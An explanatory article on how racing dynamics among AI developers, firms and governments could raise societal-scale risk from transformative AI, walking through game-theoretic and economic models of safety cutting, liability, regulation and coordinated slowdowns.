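# How interactions among developers, governments and firms could create societal-scale risk from transformative AI

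## How risk can arise between actors

Transformative AI is AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. One claim is that it could harm whole societies through the way developers, governments, firms and others respond to one another, even if none of them intends the harm or controls the outcome. For example, a developer that fears a faster rival may shorten its safety tests. The rival learns of this and shortens its own, and a government worried about losing the industry to another country hesitates to stop either of them. Each response can make sense for the party making it, but together they can leave everyone facing more risk than they wanted. This could happen without a malicious user or an AI system with goals of its own, though either could make matters worse.

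### Terms

In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) used "transformative AI" for AI that would bring about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a more inclusive term than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he wrote for, later found that most readers underestimated the size of the change it had in mind. Its chart of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history showed a much larger change after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. *Defining Unpacking Transformative AI* reports that some writers use the term more loosely, for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine.

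Open Philanthropy says the effect of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, before most of it had happened. If AI follows that pattern, choices people make under competitive pressure could determine the outcome well before anyone can observe it.

Societal-scale risk is the chance of harm to a whole society or to humanity. In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of such risks, Critch and Russell (2023) also include sufficiently widespread harms to individuals. One of their examples is the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms from various companies interacted and erased more than a trillion dollars of US stock market value within minutes. No one company was primarily responsible. People reversed the damage afterwards, so the crash is evidence that interactions between automated systems can cause harm, but much weaker evidence that such harm would last.

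### The parties and their positions

A stakeholder is any party whose choices shape AI or that is affected by it. The main stakeholders differ considerably in what they want, know and can do.

| Stakeholder | Wants | Knows | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers, which train the most capable general systems | Revenue, a lead over rivals, and often a good effect on the world | More than anyone about their own systems, little about those of rivals | Set the pace of development; test, delay or withhold a system |
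| Investors | A return on their money | Mostly what developers disclose | Fund or refuse to fund; press for growth or for caution |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Sales of computing power | Who buys how much, less about its use | Favour, limit or refuse customers |
| Firms that deploy AI | Lower costs and better products | How a system performs in daily work, little about its rare failures | Switch supplier; decide how much human oversight to keep |
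| Governments | Growth, security and public safety | Usually less than the developers they regulate | Legislate, assign liability, subsidise, negotiate with other states |
| The public | The benefits without the dangers | Least of all | Vote, protest, and choose what to buy |

What actors know matters as much as their motives. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, compared an AI company's customer to an airline passenger, who cannot judge the safety of aviation software. Customers could wait to see which systems fail, but this is a poor method when a failure may be irreversible. Developers can be overconfident about systems whose inner workings nobody fully understands. A regulator that cannot assess a system may be too strict or too lax. AI companies can also relocate fairly easily, so a national rule may lead countries to compete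 for them instead of making development safer.

Nor does each row of the table act as one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. Rows also combine: in the exercises behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), races arose between companies, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. And a party may hold a clear view without much power to act on it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a Pew poll of February 2026 in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. (The post credits an AI agent with finding the figures.)

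### A game between two labs

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles for a possible brake fault. The fault could have injured pedestrians, who had not bought the car and so had no chance to pay more for a safer one. AI may affect far more people outside the sale. The damage from a large enough disaster would exceed what any company or insurer could pay, and people not yet born cannot penalise anyone for it.

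A developer with no rivals would still spend too little on preventing harm that falls mainly on others. Competition can add a collective action problem, in which each actor does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than they could have been. Some collective action problems even benefit outsiders, as when a price war hurts the companies involved but lowers prices for their customers. If developers would themselves prefer a safer industry, an agreement among them can serve both them and the public. But if they are content with the risk to others, no such agreement will solve the problem, and the pressure has to come from outside.

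Suppose two labs are developing similar systems, and each decides, without knowing what the other will do, whether to be careful or to rush. The payoffs below are invented numbers that stand for everything a lab cares about, including profit, reputation and its own losses from an accident. Lab A's payoff comes first.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
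| **Lab A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A gets 3 for being careful and 4 for rushing. If Lab B rushes, Lab A gets 1 for being careful and 2 for rushing. Lab A does better by rushing in both cases, and Lab B faces the same payoffs. So both rush and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 each they would get if both were careful. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing only its own. A lab that became careful while the other rushed would drop from 2 to 1. Game theorists call this arrangement of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma.

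Trust between the labs does not remove the incentive to rush. Let *p* be Lab A's estimate of the probability that Lab B will be careful. For Lab A, the expected value of being careful is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and the expected value of rushing is 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Rushing is better by 1 whatever the value of *p*, so a lab would rush even if it were certain that its rival would be careful.

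The incentives have to change, and a penalty of more than 1 on any lab that rushes would be enough to make care the better choice whatever its rival does. With a penalty of 1.5, for instance, a lab gets 2.5 if it rushes alone and 0.5 if both rush. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the best explanation is that similar pressures from regulation, liability and market forces have made these companies bear more of the cost of failure.

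In another case, there is no penalty, and only the payoff of rushing alone falls, from 4 to 2.5. This could happen if customers distrust an untested product when a tested one is on its way.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **Lab A rushes** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A now does better by being careful too (3 versus 2.5). If Lab B rushes, Lab A still does better by rushing (2 versus 1). Each lab does best by matching the other, so, ignoring randomised choices, the game has two equilibria, one where both labs are careful and one where both rush. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

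The better choice now depends on how much each lab trusts its rival. Care is still worth 1 + 2*p*, but rushing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*, so care is better once *p* exceeds 2/3. A lab that is 60 per cent sure that its rival will be careful will rush, while one that is 70 per cent sure will be careful, even if both have the same values and face the same rules. The labs need assurance, meaning good grounds for each to believe that the other is holding back. Inspections or a record of kept promises might provide it. A fine would also work, but may not be needed.

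Askell and colleagues give the general condition behind these calculations and derive from it five factors that favour cooperation: more trust, a larger gain from mutual care, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from rushing alone, and a worse result when both rush. In the stag hunt, improving any one of the four payoffs by half a point in the direction that favours cooperation lowers the trust required from 2/3 to 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same change has no effect because rushing is still the better choice whatever the rival does.

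### Which game fits AI

Axios described American AI leaders as agreeing that a slowdown may soon be necessary, while no lab can risk slowing down alone. The outlet called this a prisoner's dilemma, but the description fits a stag hunt equally well, since in both games a lab that slows down alone gets the worst outcome. Which game applies depends on whether a lab would slow down if it were certain that its rivals would too.

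*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states racing to build superintelligence face a trust dilemma, which has the payoff structure of a stag hunt, because the dangers are great enough that each state would prefer restraint if it expected restraint from its rival. One technology can involve both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* accepts that building nuclear weapons may have been a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that deciding whether to use them is a stag hunt, under a few assumptions, when each side can destroy the other. By the same reasoning, labs could face one game when they train a system and another when they release it.

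Actors in a race may also face no dilemma, because rushing can leave them all better off if the risk of disaster is ignored. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both act unsafely earn 2 each per round, while two who both act safely earn 1 each, an ordering known as Deadlock. Over the whole race, before accounting for disaster, an unsafe pair can expect 68 each and a safe pair 59 each. Mutual safety becomes the better result only once the accumulated risk from unsafe play can exceed about 13 per cent. The payoffs therefore depend partly on beliefs about danger, so a lab that puts the chance of disaster at 2 per cent and a critic who puts it at 30 per cent may agree on every other number and still disagree about whether there is a problem to solve.

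A table with two choices simplifies the decisions companies face. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can take more or less care, that a company may neglect safety without meaning to, and that rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept an agreement. Labs also interact repeatedly and can reward or punish earlier conduct, so a game played once probably makes cooperation look harder than it is. Repeated interaction helps less if AI advances so fast that labs have few rounds in which to learn from each other's behaviour.

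### Where the idea came from

By the late 2010s, discussions of AI risk commonly distinguished accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, from misuse, in which people use it for unethical ends. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. They added a structural perspective, which looks at the surroundings and incentives that lead people to take risks. They illustrated this with the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and according to one prominent interpretation, this helped cause a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. This was neither an accident nor misuse in the sense above, because the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how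 much the railways mattered, so the example explains the idea but does not prove its importance.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask how AI changes the situations in which people make decisions, and how those situations change what people do with AI. Their main example of the first is nuclear deterrence. If better data collection and processing let one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so escalate early in a crisis, which could lead to war even if the war itself involved no AI systems.

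Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the opposite direction with the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigations later showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Replacing one engineer might have changed little, because a successor would have faced the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

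The Uber crash was also an accident, which shows that the three headings overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post, accepts this and warns that a category reserved for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Both points favour looking for structural causes in any harm, alongside the responsibility of the people involved. For example, the pressure on Uber's engineers helps to explain why they disabled a brake, but does not excuse them.

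Critch and Krueger (2020) came to the subject from technical research. Their paper, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, covers only human extinction, which is one part of societal-scale risk. They treat people's use of AI as delegating tasks to systems, and they sort cases by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems, always giving the number of stakeholders first.

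| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One stakeholder** | Single/single: a person uses one assistant | Single/multi: a company runs a fleet of agents |
| **Several stakeholders** | Multi/single: several governments oversee one system | Multi/multi: rival banks run their own trading programs |

A "single" stakeholder can be an institution if it is united enough for the AI system to treat it as one person. Most technical work on catastrophic risk up to 2020 concerned the single/single case, which has one stakeholder and one system. Critch and Krueger argued that this case tends to grow to include more stakeholders, more systems or both. Their argument begins with one developer in charge of one powerful system.

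1. Outsiders see how much the system can do and seek to own it or to share control of it.
2. The creators may disagree about its use. They may never have settled the question, especially if they doubted that they would succeed, and higher stakes bring out differences that did not matter before.
3. The creators can make money by copying the system and selling the copies.
4. Other research groups see what is possible and have intellectual and commercial reasons to reproduce it.

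Steps 1 and 2 increase the number of people involved, and steps 3 and 4 increase the number of AI systems. Critch and Krueger conclude that soon after one party learns to delegate effectively to one powerful system, there will probably be incentives to involve more parties and more systems. They call this the multiplicity thesis.

Other incentives could outweigh the ones this thesis describes. A developer with a long lead might gain more by keeping its system to itself than by selling copies, and Askell and colleagues cite research finding that open-ended technology races tend to end in monopolies. Steps 3 and 4 are therefore weakest where followers are slow. Steps 1 and 2 would apply even under a monopoly, since governments would still want a say and the founders could still fall out.

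A multi/multi world, in which many stakeholders delegate to many AI systems, is not necessarily dangerous. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol as a hopeful precedent, because states signed this treaty against ozone-damaging chemicals in 1987, only 14 years after the scientific discovery behind it. They also cite the flash crash and the First World War, in which military tactics lagged behind the weapons, as discouraging precedents. They do not predict which precedent AI will follow, but they recommend working out the technical problems of many-to-many delegation before the world urgently needs solutions.

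The multiplicity thesis also helps explain why labs race. An outsider that cannot get a share of control over an existing system can still gain influence by building its own, and has reason to do so before others decide how the technology is first used. Critch and Krueger therefore suggest designing systems that accept input from several stakeholders, so that fewer of them need to build a rival. Companies that shared control this way would have to comply with antitrust law, which exists partly to stop competitors from acting as one.

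## Why developers in a race may cut safety

A game with two identical developers and two choices shows why a developer can gain by rushing. It doesn't show how much safety a developer would give up, or what happens when developers are unequal in strength or there are more than two. Economists and AI researchers have built models to answer these questions. In most of them, each developer chooses a policy once and keeps to it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that developers in such a static race cannot watch one another and stop together.

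### Undercutting a rival

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its system then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

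In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, the loss the team feels because the rival won instead. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

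Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it only by going below *s* − *D*. The rival would then win with a system that works with probability of almost *s* − *D*, so that is roughly its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the rival expects (1 − *e*)*s*. The rival gains nothing by undercutting as long as

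*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*.

This simplifies to *es* ≤ *D*, so the highest safety level at which the leader keeps its lead is *s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the winner's safety is 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.25 instead, the winner's safety is 0.8. The rival would then get a payoff of 0.6 whether it won with a riskier system or let the leader win, so it has no reason to cut safety further.

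The teams reach the first of these results by cutting safety in turn. Both start at full safety. The rival cuts its safety level to just under 0.8 and moves ahead. The leader gives up a little safety to get back in front, the rival cuts again, and this continues until the leader is at 0.2. The rival could then pass it only by taking no precautions at all, which would make disaster certain. The more capable team still wins, as it would have if both had stayed at full safety, so the only effect of the cuts is a higher chance of disaster.

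When teams cut safety, all of them lose, as both labs do in the prisoner's dilemma. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, gives a team's average payoff as expected safety multiplied by the sum of the team's chance of winning and (1 − *e*) times its chance of losing. Halving expected safety therefore halves every team's average payoff.

### The number of teams and what they know

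For races with more than two teams, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. If μ is large, differences in capability matter much more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety. If μ is close to 0, capability hardly matters, and in the only equilibrium, no team takes precautions.

The effect of extra rivals is clearest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *es* more to it than a rival's win. The cut also adds a risk of ε, but this affects the team's choice only if it wins, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Setting the expected gain equal to this loss gives *s* = μ/(*en*), again with a maximum of 1.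 Doubling the number of teams halves safety if *s* is below that maximum, because each team wins less often and so less often bears the risk it has added, while it gains as much as before from being faster.

A team that knows only its own capability chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so more capable teams are more careful. When all capabilities are public, the leader's choice of *s* depends on its margin over the second team, as in the two-team example. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following chances of disaster for μ = 2.

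| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and a weak team can win only when all the others are weak too. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, however strong both are, and close races are more common than races in which every team is weak.

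Both patterns have exceptions. If skill matters little and enmity is moderate (μ = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5), two teams that know each other's capabilities have a 67 per cent chance of disaster, against 78 per cent if each knows only its own. When skill matters a lot (μ = 4 with the same enmity) and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak.

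The table does not translate directly into policy. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that teams need for an agreement. Real labs also do not fit any one column, because they see one another's released products but often not their internal systems. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) represents this gap by letting rivals observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay. The advice that depends least on what teams know is to reduce enmity, for instance through joint projects, to encourage teams to merge, and to favour technical approaches in which skimping on safety adds little speed.

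### When unsafe development spreads

Teams in that model work out their best response exactly. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes less about how well developers reason. In its evolutionary model, virtual developers race in pairs, and those who earn little tend to copy those who earn more.

In each round, a safe developer pays a cost and advances at speed 1, while an unsafe one avoids that cost and advances at a speed *v* greater than 1. Both earn some income every round, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize, which they share if they finish together. A developer that always plays unsafe has a chance *r* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. It also has some chance of being caught in each round, in which case it loses that round's income.

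When the prize is near, it far outweighs the income from each round, and the outcome depends on two comparisons. The first compares two safe developers with two unsafe ones. In the time each safe developer takes to win half a prize, each unsafe developer can expect to win (1 − *r*)*v*/2 prizes. Safe play is therefore better for both when *r* is greater than 1 − 1/*v*.

The second comparison determines which strategy developers copy. Suppose half the population is safe and half is unsafe. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe opponent and half of it against another unsafe one. It wins prizes *v* times as fast as a safe developer, but has a chance *r* of losing everything. A safe developer wins half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. On average, safe developers earn more only when *r* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*v*). If unsafe developers are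 one and a half times as fast, this threshold is 78 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in the first comparison.

| Chance of a setback | Better for developers as a group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe play | Unsafe play |
| 33% to 78% | Safe play | Unsafe play |
| Above 78% | Safe play | Safe play |

Regulation helps only in the middle row. Above it, developers are careful without regulation, and below it, enforcing care would reduce their combined earnings. Han and colleagues also included a developer that starts by acting safely and then copies its opponent's last move, but adding it did not change the boundaries between the rows.

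When the prize is distant, it matters less than the income from each round, and the conflict can reverse. Suppose a round is worth 4, safety costs 1, and unsafe developers are again one and a half times as fast, with a 60 per cent chance of discovery and a 10 per cent chance of a setback in each round. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn about 1.15 each on average. But when an unsafe developer competes with a safe one, it earns only about 0.86 on average, because customers abandon it so often, while the safe one earns about 2. Safe development therefore spreads, although both developers would earn more if both took the risk. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

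The argument against regulation depends on measuring welfare only by what the developers earn. Suppose the prize is near, unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and they face a 20 per cent chance of a setback that hits both. In the time a safe pair takes to win one prize, an unsafe pair can expect 1.2 prizes and 0.3 setbacks. If each setback also did outsiders harm worth more than two thirds of a prize, that harm would outweigh the extra 0.2 prizes. Harm to outsiders is the main concern with transformative AI, and counting it would widen the range of conditions in which regulation helps.

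The competitors in this model are also more alike than real ones. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) used the same game but let some developers have more opponents than others, while keeping their capabilities equal. On a regular grid, where everyone has the same number of opponents, the results barely changed. On networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe play became rarer for almost all combinations of speed and risk. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could then concentrate on a minority of influential developers and let the rest imitate them. Such networks may describe the many firms that build on AI better than they describe the frontier, where a handful of labs all compete with one another and the grid or the fully connected population is probably a closer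 match.

### Dividing resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) centres on scarce resources, which neither of the previous two models includes. Firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe if it does. The main result is that when a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

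A toy example, much simpler than the model in the paper, shows why. Several firms hold equal parts of a pool of resources, and each divides its resources between speed and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed. If it wins, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is the fraction of the whole pool that it spent on its own safety. Each firm cares only about winning without a catastrophe. In equilibrium, each firm spends one third of its resources on speed when there are two firms, two fifths when there are three, and three sevenths when there are four. The winner's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from one in three to one in five and then one in seven.

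Dividing the pool among more firms weakens each firm's incentive to spend on safety in two ways. First, a small firm gains more from extra speed than a large one does, because its rivals hold more of the race for it to take. Second, a firm that wins only a quarter of the time benefits from its own safety spending only a quarter of the time. In the toy example, smaller firms also have less to spend on safety, which would matter wherever safety research is a large fixed cost.

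Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part. Suppose the winner gains 10 if there is no catastrophe, every firm loses 20 if there is one, and the probability of catastrophe is 40 per cent. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, while losing to a rival is worth −0.4 × 20, or −8. Each firm would therefore rather win than let a rival win, though all would prefer that nobody built the system. *Racing to the Precipice* cannot produce this result, because in that model somebody always builds the AI and the worst possible payoff is 0.

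Whether it makes sense to limit resources depends on the same threshold. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. When the number of firms is above the critical number, it also makes AGI more dangerous on arrival. UChicago Harris reports that with few firms, however, the extra resources may make development safer, since each firm can put more into both safety and speed. A limit on computing power could therefore help in an industry with many firms and do harm in one with few.

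However, new competitors often bring new money and chips, so the pool is not fixed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled labs that keep their own computing power as others join. Every lab spends 5 per cent of its computing power on safety and divides the rest between serving customers and research that makes its systems more capable. In the model, each lab puts 11 per cent into this research when there are two labs, 50 per cent when there are three, and 95 per cent, the maximum, when there are four or five. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. Gan chose the model's parameters to reproduce the 75 per cent figure, which comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of the change is more meaningful than the exact percentages.

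These figures are for the case where an extra lab adds no danger if all labs behave as before. If every new lab brings its own danger, each lab may put a smaller share into capability research as the number of labs grows, but total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five. In three quite different models, then, more competitors usually mean more risk. The exception in *Racing to the Precipice* occurs only when teams know their own strength but not that of others, and differ a good deal in skill.

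### What safety costs and what speed wins

All these results assume that safety slows a developer down. Askell and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI when they wrote, say this holds if the people and money that go into safety could have produced a less constrained system sooner. Some measures plainly involve this trade-off, including delaying a release for more tests, limiting the speed of a self-driving car and turning down a lucrative facial recognition product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that a developer that delays a release for additional testing can lose market share to less cautious competitors.

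Other safety work improves the product. Askell and colleagues count a system as safe only if it reliably works as intended, and customers want that too. If each unit of safety took only half a unit off a team's score in the *Racing to the Precipice* model, a leader ahead by 0.2 with an enmity of 1 could maintain a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. If safety didn't slow teams at all, no team could get ahead by cutting it. The premise that safety slows development probably holds better for precautions against rare disasters, which a customer may never notice, than for everyday reliability.

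In a race, though, cheaper or more productive safety work does not deliver its full benefit. When Gan made safety research 25 per cent more productive, the labs responded by speeding up, and the chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to 66 per cent. It would have fallen to 63 per cent if they had kept to their old speed. Making every lab raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power lowered the chance to 54 per cent, even though capability research rose from 50 to 75 per cent.

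The models' results also depend on a large reward for arriving first. In Gan's baseline, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with a third when all three are level, which is well short of winner-take-all. If a head start counts for half as much, labs cut capability research from 50 to 8 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 per cent. If it counts for nothing, the chance is 12 per cent. This assumption seems to affect the results more than any other in the literature on one-time choices.

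Askell and colleagues describe advantages of being first and of coming later. The first company can secure patents, scarce chips and talented researchers, and its customers may find it costly to switch. A later company can build on the leader's research, knows more about the market and the rules, and is often more flexible. Some of the business research they cite finds that the advantages of coming later often outweigh those of being first. They say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios, in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage. AI development may also have no end point, in which case companies compete to stay ahead, and competitive pressure is greatest when the gap between them is small.

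Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that a first-mover advantage leads firms to deploy too early, and more so when their technologies are similar. Firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience, so that too few enter the market. Waiting protects the firm that waits, but it does little for the public if the rival's release is dangerous.

### When care pays for itself

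In the models of Armstrong, Bueno de Mesquita and Gan, no buyer pays extra for a safer system. Askell and colleagues start with the opposite case, which is standard in the economics of product safety. If customers can tell how safe a product is, they refuse an unsafe one or pay less for it. Selling an unsafe product also damages a company's reputation and invites lawsuits and burdensome regulation. So a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for a long time has good commercial reasons to be careful.

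Liability might raise safety in the race between two teams. Suppose the winner has to pay half the value of the prize if its system fails. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to about 0.53. The rival would have to lower its own safety to about 0.33 to overtake the leader, and at that level its expected prize of 0.33 would only equal its expected payment of 0.67 × 0.5. Liability therefore works even on a rival that cares only about winning and would ignore an appeal to good intentions.

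Liability deters a company only if someone will be left to pay damages. *Racing to the Precipice* sets every team's payoff to 0 after a disaster, and a court can take nothing more from a company that has already lost everything. Liability and concern for reputation therefore mainly discourage failures that a company would survive, such as a product that gives dangerous advice or leaks private data. They can still reduce the risk of disaster where the same precautions prevent both kinds of failure.

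Even for survivable failures, self-interest leads companies to invest in safety only if several conditions hold. The company must know how safe its system is, and customers must know before they buy or soon afterwards. Managers must not be free to gamble with the company's future. Victims must be able to show who harmed them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. CNAS (2026), an American national security think tank, notes that some AI business models may lead users to demand more safety and others less.

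Spending on safety also doesn't pay for itself when the harm falls on people other than the developer and its customer. For example, a government that buys facial recognition to watch its critics does not want safeguards against that use. Askell and colleagues report that Microsoft called for regulation requiring companies to invest in reducing such risks, which would impose the same cost on its competitors.

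To analyse a worst case, Askell and colleagues assume that developers care only about profit. But founders, investors and employees also care how their systems affect other people, and this concern nearly always favours caution. In *Racing to the Precipice* it would appear as low enmity, since a team that mainly wants AI to go well loses little if a careful rival builds it first. Askell and colleagues add that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

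## When rivals can slow down together

Real developers can watch one another and change speed as they go. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would also pause. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange, which sounds like a stag hunt. They have built two models in which firms care only about profit and respond to what their rivals do. In both, firms can sometimes slow down without a government making them.

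### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the later of the two papers, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research or institutional readiness, rises at a fixed speed *g*. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. This rate may rise as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

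A firm's profit grows at rate *a* when it advances at full speed, and shrinks at a smaller rate *b* when its rival does. If both firms race, always advancing at full speed, each firm's profit grows at *a* − *b*. Pacing means limiting capability growth to a rate that safety work can match. If both firms pace along the threshold, each firm's profit grows only at *g*(*a* − *b*), but they face no danger.

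The comparison is simplest if the hazard rate has the same value, *h*, everywhere above the threshold. Two level firms start at the threshold with profits of 1 a year each, and they discount future profits at a rate *r*. An income that grows forever is worth today's income divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate, and a constant hazard works like extra discounting. To each firm, then,

- racing together is worth 1/(*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*), and
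- pacing together is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)).

With *r* = 0.15, *a* − *b* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.5, pacing is worth 10. Racing is worth 11.1 if the hazard rate is 0.04 a year, 9.1 if it is 0.06, and the same as pacing if it is 0.05. A hazard rate of 0.04 means about a one in three chance of disaster within ten years, yet both firms would still rather race, because each counts only its own lost profits. If firms also cared about the harm to others, they would start pacing at a lower hazard rate.

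This shows which path both firms prefer, but not which path they would keep to. For pacing, the answer is the same. A firm that breaks away from a tie and races sets the frontier by itself, so it faces the same hazard as if both had raced and earns at least as much, whatever its rival does. When joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, either firm can profit by breaking away, so pacing cannot last below a hazard rate of (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), which is 0.05 here.

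Racing stops being an equilibrium only at a higher hazard rate. If a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races holds back to the threshold, it avoids the hazard *h* but gives up (1 − *g*)*a* of profit growth. The rival's progress costs it *b* either way. The firm therefore gains by holding back, at least briefly, only if *h* is greater than (1 − *g*)*a*. This upper boundary is 0.15 if *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.2. Two firms that hold back together each give up less, because each also benefits from the other's restraint.

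| Hazard rate above the threshold | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Only racing |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Only pacing |

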